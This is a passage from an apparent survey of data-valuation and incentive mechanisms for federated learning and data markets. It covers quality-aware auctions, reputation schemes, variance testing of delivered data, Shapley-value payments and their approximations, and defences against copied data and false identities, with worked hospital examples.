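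Zeng and colleagues extend the formula to several winners, but their expression for the probability of winning is wrong because it omits the number of ways rivals can finish ahead. With three bidders and three places, everyone is certain to win, yet their formula gives a bidder of median efficiency a 3/4 chance. The simulated devices used this formula to bid, so their bids are not the ones self-interested devices would settle on.

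A small example in the paper shows how the ranking works. Five devices compete for three places, and the score is half of the smaller of data and bandwidth, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus the price. The cheapest device asks for 0.10 but has little bandwidth, so it comes last with a score of 0.06. The three winners each ask for 0.20. (Zeng and colleagues list the winners' scores of 0.175, 0.221 and 0.300 as their payments, but under their own rule each should receive 0.20.)

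In the main simulations, 100 devices competed for 20 places in each round, and devices scored higher if they had more data and a wider range of categories. Compared with choosing devices at random, the auction cut the number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy by 42% to 68%, depending on the dataset. Zeng and colleagues also ran the auction on a cluster of 32 machines. Training an image classifier to 50% accuracy took 8 rounds and 428 seconds with the auction, compared with almost 17 rounds and 1,553 seconds with random choice.

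These results show that it helps to pick contributors with more and broader data, if the organiser knows who they are. They don't show that the auction can identify these contributors, because no simulated device lied. Zeng and colleagues assume that devices will provide what they bid, and suggest a blacklist for those that don't. Their proof that devices gain nothing by lying about quality covers only devices that claim less than they have, so it doesn't apply to C's overstatement.

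### Reputation instead of promises

An organiser that can't trust a contributor's description of its data can look at the contributor's past work, as in a 2021 design by Zhang, Wu and Pan. Tu and colleagues explain that some earlier auctions judged quality by how far a contributor's mix of data departed from the overall mix. An organiser in federated learning can't measure this because it never sees the overall mix.

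The 2021 auction instead gives every contributor a reputation score. The organiser divides each bid by the bidder's reputation and selects as many contributors as it wants, starting with the lowest result. After training, it measures what each winner contributed and updates the scores. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have reputations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their bids of $3, $2 and $1 become 3.33, 4 and 5, so C ranks last despite bidding the least. If the organiser needs only one hospital, A could have bid up to 0.9 × 4 = $3.60 and still won.

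The organiser needs a rule for turning past updates into a score. Tan (2023), in *Hire When You Need to*, uses a simple one. A round counts as good if the contributor's own trained model performs at least as well as the previous shared model, and as bad otherwise. The reputation is

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2),

where each round counts for less the longer ago it was. If a round loses a tenth of its weight every time a new one is added, a contributor with a long perfect record has a reputation of about 0.92, and a newcomer has 0.5.

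The newcomer starts well behind, however good its data, and can only catch up if somebody hires it. The established contributor can start cheating and still be hired on its reputation. With these numbers, even after sending worthless updates for six rounds in a row, it outranks an honest newcomer who asks for the same price. Without the discount for old rounds, fifty good rounds would let it send worthless updates for another fifty before it lost this advantage. Once its score has fallen below 0.5, it would do better to come back under a new name.

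Tan's test of a good round is also easy to pass. A contributor can return the shared model unchanged, and the round counts as good because the returned model performs exactly as well as the shared one. But an honest hospital with a few hundred scans of unusual patients may fail, because a model trained on those scans alone can do worse on typical cases, even if the scans are data the other contributors lack.

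Tan is mainly concerned with fairness to contributors with weak reputations. Reputation schemes keep hiring the same few contributors, which narrows the training data, and a contributor that has fallen below the threshold may never get a chance to recover. Tan instead has the organiser spread its budget over the rounds and start with the lowest bidders, since it knows little about anyone. If the model then improves too slowly, the organiser pays for contributors with better reputations. If training is on track, it spends as little as it can. In experiments on three datasets, this cost about 34% less than the best existing method and gave the organiser nearly 3% more total utility, so most of the gain is money saved. It is unclear from the experiments whether a contributor could exploit the early rounds, when a low bid is enough to be hired.

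### Testing the data after delivery

Another approach is to let sellers make claims about their data and refuse to pay if the claims turn out to be false. Tu and colleagues describe an auction that imposes a heavy penalty on any seller who can't supply the data it offered. Such a penalty is straightforward when the claim is about quantity. Hu and colleagues extend the idea to quality, which the buyer can estimate only roughly.

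They start from the auction in the previous section, where the buyer knows how noisy each seller's data is. The buyer wants to estimate a single number, such as an average. If it buys n records with variance V at a price of p, its total loss is

β·V/n + p·n,

where V/n is the expected squared error and β is what a unit of squared error costs the buyer. The loss is smallest at n = √(βV/p), where it equals 2·√(β·pV). Price and noise matter only through their product, which is why the buyer ranks sellers by pV, the price of a unit of information.

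Let s₂ be the runner-up's score. The winner receives s₂/V for each record and supplies V·√(β/s₂) records. In the earlier example, hospital A had a cost of $3 per record and a variance of 4, so it scored 12, and hospital B scored 18. Hospital C's records cost only $1 each, but their variance is 25, so it scores 25 and comes last. A therefore wins, and s₂ is 18. If β is 4.5 million, A supplies 2,000 records at $4.50 each. It receives $9,000, spends $6,000 and makes $3,000.

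Now suppose the buyer has to ask the sellers for their variances. The total payment is √(β·s₂), which doesn't depend on what the winner reports, but the winner must supply records in proportion to the variance it reports. If A claims a variance of 2, it still receives $9,000 but supplies only 1,000 records, so its profit doubles to $6,000. The buyer's expected squared error also doubles. Understating its variance also lowers a seller's score, so a bad seller can beat a good one. If C claims a variance of 5, its score is 5 and it wins. It receives about $7,350 for about 3,060 records, and the buyer's expected squared error is four times what it would have been with an honest A.

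To prevent this, Hu and colleagues have the buyer estimate the variance from the delivered records. If the estimate is higher than the seller's claim, the contract is void and the seller gets nothing, although it has already paid to produce the data.

If the test were perfect, honesty would be each seller's best choice whatever the others reported. A seller that understated its variance would always fail the test and not recover its costs. One that overstated it would pass, but would have to supply more records for the same money. If A claimed 5 instead of 4, it would deliver 2,500 records for its $9,000 and make $1,500 instead of $3,000. A seller whose honest score is too high to win would also lose money if it lied to win.

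### When the test is noisy

A real test can only estimate the variance from the delivered records, and the estimate can be too high by chance. The obvious test fails a seller if the sample variance exceeds the claimed variance, which happens to honest sellers about half the time. A would then receive $9,000 half the time but spend $6,000 every time, losing $1,500 on average. In general, an honest winner breaks even only if its chance of passing is at least its own score divided by the runner-up's, which for A is 12/18, or 67%. A test that fails half of all honest sellers would drive away every honest winner whose score is more than half the runner-up's.

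The buyer therefore has to be lenient. It can subtract a margin from its estimate, chosen so that an honest seller fails only about 5% of the time. A's expected profit is then 0.95 × 9,000 − 6,000 = $2,550. This leaves some room for exaggeration, but not much with 2,000 records. If the records follow a normal distribution, the margin is only about 5% of the variance, and understating the variance by even 1% would save A $60 but lose it about $380 on average through the higher risk of failing. A does better to claim slightly more than the true variance, about 4.1, which requires a few more records but almost eliminates the risk. Under the strict test, it would have to claim about 4.3.

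When the purchase is small, A again has an incentive to understate its variance. If the buyer wanted only 50 records, the margin would be about a third of the variance, and A's best choice would be to understate it by around 3%.

Hu and colleagues prove that these distortions fade as the purchase grows, so the rule is approximately truthful for large purchases. Every seller, except those at the very top of the range for cost or noise, has a nearly honest report that is close to its best choice whatever the others report. This report slightly overstates the seller's variance, as a buffer against bad luck, and slightly raises its price to cover the remaining risk of going unpaid. A seller who reports this way doesn't lose money on average. For well-behaved data, the most it could gain by reporting something else shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is a lower bound on the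 number of records bought.

The buyer's total loss is also higher because it doesn't know the sellers' costs. Had it known that A would sell for $3, its loss would have been about $14,700 instead of $18,000. This 22% increase depends only on how close the runner-up is, and occurs even when the buyer knows everyone's quality. The noisy test adds a further loss, which vanishes as the purchase grows.

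The simulations used a setting closer to machine learning. A buyer wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with human labellers, and ten sellers offer labelled images. Sellers differ in how many independent people labelled each image. The buyer can count the labels, but it can't see whether a seller has reused some of them or hired people who tend to agree with each other. Each seller states how many independent labels each image has, and the buyer uses 200 reference images to convert that number into a variance. After delivery, the buyer estimates the number of independent labels again from the data.

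Hu and colleagues varied one seller's claim while the other nine were honest. Without a test, the seller did best by claiming as many labels as possible. With either a strict or a lenient test, its best claim was close to the truth, though it understated its quality quite a lot under the strict test and only a little under the lenient one. As the buyer put more weight on accuracy, and so bought more, the best claim moved towards the truth, considerably faster under the lenient test. The lenient test also made taking part worthwhile for many more kinds of seller. In a second simulation, with normally distributed data and purchases as small as 15 records, the lenient test led to mild exaggeration instead. The main simulations fixed the seller's price at its true cost, so they didn't test combined lies about price and quality.

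The method buys from only one seller, because when quality is a single number, buying everything from the seller with the lowest score is cheapest. An organiser training a diagnostic model, however, usually wants scans from several hospitals with different patients, a case Hu and colleagues leave to future work. The method also assumes that sellers know how noisy their data is and can't change the noise level. The buyer keeps the data even when the seller fails the test, so a dishonest buyer would gain by falsely announcing a failure. The seller could detect this by repeating the calculation on its own copy of the data, but it would need a third party to settle the dispute.

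The most important assumption is that the delivered records are real. The proofs cover sellers that lie about their price and variance, but not sellers that alter the data. The buyer estimates quality from the records, so hospital C could make up 2,000 values that cluster tightly around a plausible average. Their sample variance would be tiny, so C could claim to have the best data in the auction and pass the test. To catch this, the buyer would need something to compare the records with, such as its own test data or other hospitals' records.

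## How the Shapley value divides payment among contributors

Records that a hospital made up might pass a consistency test, but they are unlikely to help a model read real scans. An organiser can therefore base payment on how the data affects the model. This requires a *valuation function* v, which assigns a number to any combination of datasets. The number is usually the test accuracy of a model trained on that combination. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, were among the first to value training data this way. They stress that a dataset has no fixed value, because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the accuracy measure and the rest of the data.

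That makes it hard to divide the credit, because the same dataset can add a lot to one combination and nothing to another.

### Six joining orders

In another example, three hospitals contribute scans to train a model. Without any data, the model can only guess, and is right 50% of the time. Hospital A's scans raise accuracy by 20 points. Hospital B holds the same scans, so it also adds 20 points alone, but nothing if A has already joined. Hospital C has different patients, and its scans add 10 points whoever else takes part. Together, the three hospitals raise accuracy by 30 points, and the organiser has $1,000 to pay out for each point.

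One simple rule is *leave-one-out*, which pays each hospital for the accuracy that the group would lose without it. A and B hold identical scans, so the group would lose nothing if either one left, and neither is paid. C gets $10,000, and two-thirds of the improvement earns no payment. The rule can also pay too much. If one hospital held scans and another held the matching diagnoses, neither dataset would be useful alone, so the rule would pay each hospital the full value of the pair.

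The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, instead imagines the hospitals joining one at a time. Each gets credit for the accuracy it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
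| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each hospital receives $10,000. A and B split the credit for the scans they have in common.

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same hospitals arrive before hospital i:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of hospitals, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which the hospitals before i are exactly those in S, and the second is what i adds to S. Hospital A arrives first in a third of the orders and adds 20. It arrives after C but before B in a sixth of them and also adds 20. In the rest it arrives after B and adds nothing. That gives 20/3 + 20/6 = 10, as in the table.

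### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions.

- **Symmetry.** Two contributors who add the same amount to every group receive the same payment. A and B can't receive different amounts just because A signed up first.
- **No pay for no contribution.** A contributor whose data never changes the model's accuracy, whichever group it joins, receives nothing. B doesn't fall under this condition, because it adds 20 points whenever A is absent.
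- **Additivity.** If the total score is the sum of two separate scores, each contributor's payment is the sum of its payments for the two. The organiser can therefore work out a hospital's value for each test case and add up the results.
- **Full division.** The payments add up to the value of the model trained on everyone's data. Leave-one-out fails this condition, since it hands out only 10 of the 30 points.

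The first three conditions do not determine the formula, even up to a constant multiplier, although Ghorbani and Zou state that they do. A family of weighted averages called semivalues satisfies all three. One of these is the Banzhaf value, which weights every group equally. Shapley's formula is the only semivalue that also satisfies full division.

A Shapley payment can be negative. Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 health centres across the UK for predicting several cancers, and Nottingham's value for colon cancer was clearly negative. In the full dataset, older people were much more likely to receive a diagnosis, but in Nottingham's data age made no significant difference. Ghorbani and Zou suspect this mismatch made the model worse. If the organiser applied the formula strictly, it would charge Nottingham, which would be better off not taking part. If it paid Nottingham nothing instead,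 the payments to the other centres would exceed the model's total value.

### Avoiding millions of retrained models

The Shapley formula needs the value of every possible group, so with n contributors the organiser has to train up to 2ⁿ − 1 models. For eight hospitals that is 255 models, which take about 11 days to train at an hour each. For 22 health centres it is about 4.2 million models, or nearly 480 years.

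The organiser can draw random orders for contributors to join, record what each contributor adds, and average the results. Ghorbani and Zou also stop partway through an order once the accuracy is close to that of the full model, and give the remaining contributors zero credit for that order.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, showed that with M contributors, M·ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) orders are enough to keep every estimate within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ. Suppose the organiser wants to be 95% sure that no estimate is off by more than 5 accuracy points. For eight hospitals the formula gives about 5,900 orders, so it would be quicker to train all 255 models. For 22 centres it gives about 16,000 orders, but a tighter version of the same argument reduces this to about 1,400, which means training about 30,000 models.

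But an error of 5 points may be far too large. If 22 centres share 30 points, the average centre's value is only 1.4. As the number of contributors grows, each value shrinks and the estimates have to be more precise.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out how fast the values shrink. When k typical contributors have already joined, a newcomer with n_i records makes up a share of roughly n_i/(k·n̄) of the pool, where n̄ is the average number of records per contributor. What it adds is about that share times c_i, a measure of how usefully its data differs from everyone else's. Averaging over k gives

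φ_i ≈ (n_i / n̄) · c_i · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I,

where I is the number of contributors. Going from 100 contributors to 1,000 cuts a contributor's value to about a seventh. For the relative error to vanish, the number of sampled orders should grow faster than I²/(ln I)², so ten times as many contributors need about 44 times as many orders, each of them ten times as long. In simulations with up to 3,500 contributors, the sampled estimates improved faster than this worst case. The analysis assumes that accuracy depends only on the mix of data in the pool and not on its size, which is a strong assumption for hospitals that collaborate because each has too few scans.

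In federated learning, the server can calculate Shapley values without any extra training. After each round it has an update from every hospital, so it can average the updates from any subset of hospitals and test the resulting model. It uses these tests to calculate each hospital's Shapley value for that round's improvement, then adds up the values over the whole training run. With eight hospitals and 100 rounds, this takes 25,500 tests. GTG-Shapley, a method from 2022, reduces the number of tests by sampling orders in which hospitals are added and skipping rounds in which the model barely improves.

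The result is a slightly different quantity. It measures how much each update helped a model that everyone had already shaped, rather than what would have happened if a hospital had never taken part. If the server picks only some hospitals in each round, the others earn nothing for that round, so two hospitals with identical data can end up with different totals.

*FedMark-FM* (Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) applies a version of the Shapley value to contributors who adapt a large language model by supplying documents, prompts or small sets of extra weights. It estimates each contributor's value from sampled groups, pays according to the low end of the margin of error, and scales the payments to fit a budget. In a test with a contributor who planted malicious instructions, its accuracy was 7.5 to 8.1 points higher than that of choosing contributors by volume, by leave-one-out or by an ordinary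 federated Shapley value. The method also penalises suspicious contributions, so the gain doesn't come from better estimates alone.

They also tried counting only the joining orders that match the sequence in which the finished system uses the parts, with documents before prompts and prompts before extra weights. This changed about a third of the contributors selected but made no significant difference to accuracy, so the accuracy results didn't show which division of the credit was right.

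**Valuing data within a single training run.** Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, go further and split training into its individual steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of records and calculates a *gradient* for each, meaning the direction of change in the model's weights that would most increase the error on that record. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Because the move is small, a record reduces the error on a test case roughly in proportion to how well the two gradients line up:

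φ_z ≈ Σ_t η_t · ∇ℓ(w_t, test case) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z).

The sum runs over the steps in which record z was in the batch. η_t is the size of the step, w_t is the weights at that point, and ℓ is the error. In this approximation the effects of the records in a batch add up, so each record's Shapley value for the step is its own term, which can be computed without testing combinations of records. A more exact version adds a correction that lowers the value of records with near-copies in the same batch.

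Wang and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2, a small language model. The simple version took almost no longer than ordinary training, and its estimates of the change in error at each step were off by less than 10%. The corrected version took about twice as long and was off by less than 4%. These figures apply to single steps and don't measure how far a contributor's final payment might be from the exact value. The organiser must also have its test cases ready before training starts.

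The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most large models with Adam, a method that rescales each update using the history of earlier ones. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to Adam. Training kept 95% of its normal speed, and the estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the true effect of each record on a single step, compared with 0.84 for estimates based on plain gradient descent.

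Ding and colleagues also valued the same records under both training methods by retraining the model many times, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because values from retraining vary a lot between attempts. But if most of it is real, the organiser's choice of training method could decide which hospitals earn the most.

### A marketplace that pays by Shapley value

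So far the organiser has had a fixed sum to hand out. Agarwal and colleagues designed a market in which the money comes from buyers. In their example, a logistics company wants to forecast demand and could use data on how many people visit various shops. It can't judge which shops' data would help, so it can't sensibly bid for any of it. But it knows what a better forecast is worth, so it bids on the improvement in its forecast.

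Buyers arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

1. The market sets a price p for a point of accuracy before it sees the buyer's bid.
2. The buyer submits its prediction task and a bid b, the amount it would pay for each extra point.
3. If b is at least p, the market trains a model on all the data. If not, it first degrades the data, for example by adding noise, and does so more the further the bid falls short.
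4. The buyer receives predictions, never the data itself, and pays according to the accuracy it gets.
5. The market divides the payment among the sellers by estimated Shapley value, and updates the price.

Paying its own bid would give the buyer a reason to bid low. The market therefore uses Myerson's rule, which also lies behind the critical payments in reverse auctions. If G(z) is the accuracy that a bid of z would bring, the buyer pays

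b · G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz.

Suppose the three hospitals sell through this market at a price of $1,000 a point, and the accuracy gain rises in a straight line from 0 to 30 points as the bid rises from $0 to $1,000. A clinic that values a point at $600 and bids $600 gets 18 points, worth $10,800 to it, and pays $5,400, so it gains $5,400. If it bid $1,000, it would get 30 points, worth $18,000, and pay $15,000, for a gain of $3,000. If it bid $300, it would get 9 points, worth $5,400, and pay $1,350, for a gain of $4,050. Bidding honestly is best whatever other buyers do, provided that a higher bid never leads to worse predictions, that buyers don't misstate their task, and that each buyer comes only once, since a regular customer might bid low to bring down later prices.

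If every buyer valued a point at $600, the market would earn $9,000 from each at a price of $600, but only $5,400 at $1,000 and $4,500 at $300. Bids aren't known in advance, so the market keeps a list of candidate prices. After each sale it calculates what every price on the list would have earned, gives more weight to the better ones, and draws the next price at random according to the weights. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best single price in hindsight shrinks towards zero as more buyers arrive.

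The market uses one price for all the data because learning a separate price for each dataset would take too long. This can reduce its revenue when different buyers need different datasets. The design also doesn't account for competition between buyers. A hedge fund might pay a lot for data its competitors don't have, and much less once everyone can buy it.

### Do high scores mark useful data?

If Shapley values measure usefulness, a model trained on the highest-scoring data should beat one trained on a random selection of the same size. Early results were encouraging. Ghorbani and Zou found that mislabelled records had some of the lowest values, and that removing low-value patients from a cancer dataset improved predictions. Leave-one-out was no better than random selection at finding mislabelled records for two of the three models they tried.

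Later work found that this doesn't always hold. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) showed that the scores work well when the data is of mixed quality, but that otherwise the top-scoring records may be no better than a random choice. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* They explain that a single score per dataset can't show which datasets overlap, as the three hospitals illustrate. Suppose the organiser can afford only two datasets. All three have a value of 10, so the scores give no reason to prefer one pair over another, but A and B together are worth 20 points, while either of them with C is worth 30.

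The scores work better on mixed-quality data because a wrongly labelled record tends to harm the model whichever records it is combined with. When Tian and colleagues added wrong labels to their data, selection by Shapley value improved as the share of wrong labels rose.

They also propose a remedy that uses additivity. The organiser calculates each record's value separately for each test case, then picks records one at a time, giving less and less credit for further help on test cases that earlier picks already cover. After picking A, the organiser would pass over B, which helps with the same cases, and choose C. This method beat plain Shapley selection in all their experiments, with clean data and with wrong labels, and added little computing time. The organiser can use it to choose which records to buy, but not to split the money afterwards.

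Other recent results are more favourable to Shapley scores:

- In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025), models trained on the top-scoring data reached a target accuracy of 69.6%, while models trained on random selections didn't reach it reliably. The scores came from noisy data.
- *Local Shapley* (2026) describes a cheaper estimator that picked training data at least as well as standard ones, although in one setting its scores correlated only moderately with theirs. To select data, it is enough to get the top of the ranking right. A payment rule needs the amounts to be right as well.
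- Wang and colleagues gave negative values to about 16% of a sample from the Pile, a large and already filtered collection of text. After they removed this text, the model needed about 25% fewer training steps to reach the same test error.
- Ding and colleagues trained a model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of the training data gave an accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after removing a random 10%. When they removed 20%, the gap shrank to 0.35 points, or about three of the 872 test sentences.

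Nearly all of these experiments score individual records. They say less about whether the formula ranks whole hospitals correctly.

### What the axioms leave out

The four axioms don't account for the cost of data. Agarwal and colleagues assume that sellers already have their data, can't improve it and have no privacy concerns, so they would accept any payment. But a hospital's Shapley payment may not cover the expense of collecting and labeling its scans, in which case the rule isn't individually rational.

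A contributor's payment also depends on who else joins. If B stays away, A receives $20,000 for the same scans that earned it $10,000 when B joined. A therefore has a reason to keep B out, and neither can know what its data will earn until the list of contributors is final. Payment also depends on chance. Two hospitals with the same kind of patients and the same number of scans could receive quite different amounts because one happened to record more informative cases. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) treats each contributor's dataset as a random sample from a larger population, which makes the Shapley value itself random, and estimates both its average and how much it varies.

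Finally, the formula includes no check that the submitted data is honest. A good test set gives some protection, since invented scans that make the model worse will earn little or nothing. But the axioms only ensure that payment is divided fairly given the data submitted. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* that under existing schemes contributors can raise their payments by submitting duplicated or noisy data.

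In federated learning, the organiser also has to trust contributors during the valuation. It relies on the hospitals to retrain the model for different groups, and it can't see which records they use. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* that a contributor who switches data between these runs can raise its Shapley value by up to 210%.

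## Copied data, false identities and other ways to inflate a Shapley payment

A hospital can raise its Shapley payment by submitting the same data again under another name, which researchers call *replication*. In the example from the last section, hospitals A and B hold the same scans, which raise the model's accuracy by 20 points, and C's scans add another 10. At $1,000 a point, each hospital receives $10,000. Suppose A registers a second hospital under another name and submits its scans again. Three contributors then share the credit for the 20 points, so each gets $6,667. A collects two of these payments, a total of $13,333, while B's payment falls by a third. The organiser still pays out $30,000, and the model is no better.

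If B also registers a second identity, both hospitals are back at $10,000, but the organiser now has to value five contributors, which takes 31 trained models instead of 7. A can then get ahead again by registering a third identity, which would raise its payment to $12,000. This stops only when new identities become too difficult or expensive to set up. A licensed hospital can't easily invent another identity, but an anonymous volunteer can open new accounts for almost nothing.

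### Why copies earn money

A copy earns credit only if it joins before every other copy of the same scans. A's total is therefore whatever its scans add when the first of its identities joins. With more identities, the first one tends to join earlier, when fewer hospitals with the same scans have already joined. With one identity, A comes before B in half of the joining orders. With two it does so in two-thirds of them, and with nine in nine-tenths, for a total of $18,000. Each new identity adds less than the one before. The second adds $3,333 to A's total, the third $1,667 and the fourth $1,000.

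Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved the general version for valuation functions that are submodular, meaning they have diminishing returns, and that give a copy no value in a group that already has the original. An extra identity then never lowers a contributor's total Shapley payment. As identities multiply, the total approaches what the data would be worth if nobody else took part, which is $20,000 for A. C already receives the full stand-alone value of its scans, so it can't gain by copying them. Contributors whose data overlaps most with other people's gain the most from replication.

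The second condition holds roughly in practice. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, gave ten contributors 1,000 images each of a different handwritten digit, and let one of them add as many as 50 copies of its set. Overall accuracy fell only slightly. Copying the 4s made the model a little worse at recognising 0s, so heavy copying can harm the model somewhat as well as earn undeserved money.

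### Changing the weights

Han and colleagues trace the problem to how much weight the Shapley formula gives to small groups. Let z(c) be what a contributor's data adds, on average, to a group of c other contributors. Any semivalue pays a weighted average of these numbers. A's scans add 20 points to an empty group. They add 10 on average to a group of one, because they add nothing to B and 20 to C, and they add nothing to B and C together. The table shows the weights on each group size, and A's total payment, as A registers more identities:

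| Rule and number of identities | No others | One other | Two others | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, one | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $10,000 |
| Shapley, two | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | $13,333 |
| Banzhaf, one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $10,000 |
| Banzhaf, two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $10,000 |
| Banzhaf, three | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | $7,500 |

Under the Shapley value, copying shifts weight towards small groups, where data is worth most. The Banzhaf weights do not change when A registers a second identity, so A's two identities earn $5,000 each, the same $10,000 in total as before. A third identity lowers the total, and further ones drive it towards zero. Han and colleagues proved that this happens whenever their two conditions hold. They also showed that a semivalue is safe if and only if copying never increases the combined weight on the smallest groups, for any cutoff between small and large.

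The drawback is that the organiser no longer divides the full value of the model. After A's first copy, the Banzhaf payments add up to $25,000 instead of $30,000, and B bears the entire loss. If the organiser scaled all the payments up to reach $30,000 again, A would get $12,000 and copying would be profitable. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, warn that rescaling can turn a loss from false identities into a gain, so whether Banzhaf is robust depends on which version the organiser uses.

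Han and colleagues also built a "Robust Shapley value", which keeps the Shapley weights for larger groups and cuts them for small ones. Under this rule, hospital A gets $6,667 whether it registers once or twice. But even if everyone is honest, the three hospitals together receive only $21,667.

The experiments tested the rules on forest survey data and two sets of images, with three to five honest contributors and one that kept adding copies. The copier's share of the Shapley payments grew in every setting, while the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values resisted the copying. Leave-one-out payments are safe in theory, because removing a contributor whose data has a copy in the pool makes no difference. In the experiments, however, they varied with the randomness of training, because each payment depends on the difference between just two models.

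A contributor might add noise to its copies to make them harder to spot, but this hardly helps against a robust semivalue. If a disguised copy adds at most ε to the value of a group that already contains another version of the same data, a contributor with k copies gains at most (k + 1)·ε from the disguise.

### Paying less for similar data

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a more direct fix for their data market. The organiser measures how similar each pair of datasets is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduces every Shapley payment accordingly:

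payment = Shapley value × exp(−λ · total similarity to all the other datasets).

With λ set to the natural logarithm of 2, one identical dataset elsewhere in the pool halves a contributor's payment, and two cut it to a quarter. This penalty is just strong enough to remove any gain from copying, because a contributor that makes one copy collects for two identities but receives at most half as much for each.

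In the example, A and B have a similarity of 1. Suppose neither resembles C. A and B then get $5,000 each instead of $10,000, even if nobody cheats. If A adds a copy, its two identities together get $3,333.

| Rule | Nobody copies: A, B, C | Total | A copies once: A, B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 | 30.0 | 13.3, 6.7, 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Shapley, reduced for similarity | 5.0, 5.0, 10.0 | 20.0 | 3.3, 1.7, 10.0 | 15.0 |
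| Banzhaf | 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.0, 5.0, 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Banzhaf, scaled up to the full value | 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 | 30.0 | 12.0, 6.0, 12.0 | 30.0 |
| Robust Shapley | 6.7, 6.7, 8.3 | 21.7 | 6.7, 3.3, 8.3 | 18.3 |

(Payments in thousands of dollars.)

Honest hospitals whose data overlaps can be paid much less under the Banzhaf value or the similarity rule than under the Shapley value. Suppose eight hospitals independently collected scans that were equivalent for training and together worth $20,000. Each would get $2,500 under the Shapley value, $156 under the Banzhaf value and about $20 under the similarity rule.

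Agarwal and colleagues proved that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full value and make copying unprofitable. Suppose A and B are the only contributors and hold identical data. A rule that can't tell them apart must give each of them half. If A adds a copy from a second account, the organiser sees three identical datasets and must give each a third, so A gets two-thirds. To prevent this, the organiser has to hold some money back or find out who is behind each account.

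If the hospitals are rivals, A may also copy data to reduce B's payment, even at a loss to itself. Under the similarity rule, copying costs A $1,667 and B $3,333. Under the Banzhaf value, A's first copy costs it nothing and halves B's payment. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) therefore distinguishes weak robustness, under which a copier can't gain, from strict robustness, under which copying leaves everyone's payment unchanged.

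### Making every identity buy the model

Ohrimenko and colleagues designed a market in which everyone who supplies data must also buy the resulting model. Each participant pays a deposit large enough to cover an improvement from its own model to a perfect one. Once the shared model is ready, each participant gets back the part that corresponds to improvement it didn't receive, and the organiser divides the remaining money among the participants.

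It uses Shapley values for this, but with a changed valuation function:

v(S) = G(S) + Σ [ G(S) − G(j) ], summed over every j in S.

G(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the data of group S, and G(j) is the accuracy participant j could achieve alone. The function counts the model's quality once, and then again for each member that benefits from it.

The example measures accuracy in points above guesswork. A and B each improve from 20 to 30 and pay $10,000, while C improves from 10 to 30 and pays $20,000. Of the $40,000, A and B get back $10,476 each and C gets back $19,048. All three end up with a better model, but A and B also gain $476 each, while C, which learned the most from the others, pays a net $952.

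If A joins twice, its second identity pays another $10,000 for an improvement that A already has. The pot grows to $50,000, but A pays $20,000 in total and receives $16,667, so copying turns its $476 gain into a $3,333 loss. The payments always add up to zero, so the scheme is budget balanced. It still isn't strictly robust, because A's copying also turns B's $476 gain into a $1,667 loss, while C comes out $5,000 ahead.

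Ohrimenko and colleagues ran a similar test on handwritten digits. One contributor held images of 0 and 8, the other held images of 2 and 8, and the task was to tell all three digits apart. The second contributor added as many as four copies. With plain accuracy as the valuation function, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest contributor's fell. With the changed function, the two values stayed equal regardless of the number of copies. Since every copy also has to buy the model, the copier would have lost money.

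The proof that copying is never profitable assumes that a dataset adds more to a larger collection, as when each party holds a missing piece of the task. Han and colleagues assume the opposite, which is also what usually happens when one adds more of the same data. Ohrimenko and colleagues say that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and copying loses money in the A, B, C example, where returns never increase. But there is no general guarantee for non-increasing returns. The market also leaves out anyone who has data to sell but no use for the model.

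### Giving copies no credit

Falconer and colleagues use another approach, which works when sellers supply different measurements of the same events. In their case study, wind farms sell recent output figures to another farm, which uses them to forecast its own output. The buyer's model is a regression, which multiplies each seller's figures by a weight and adds up the results.

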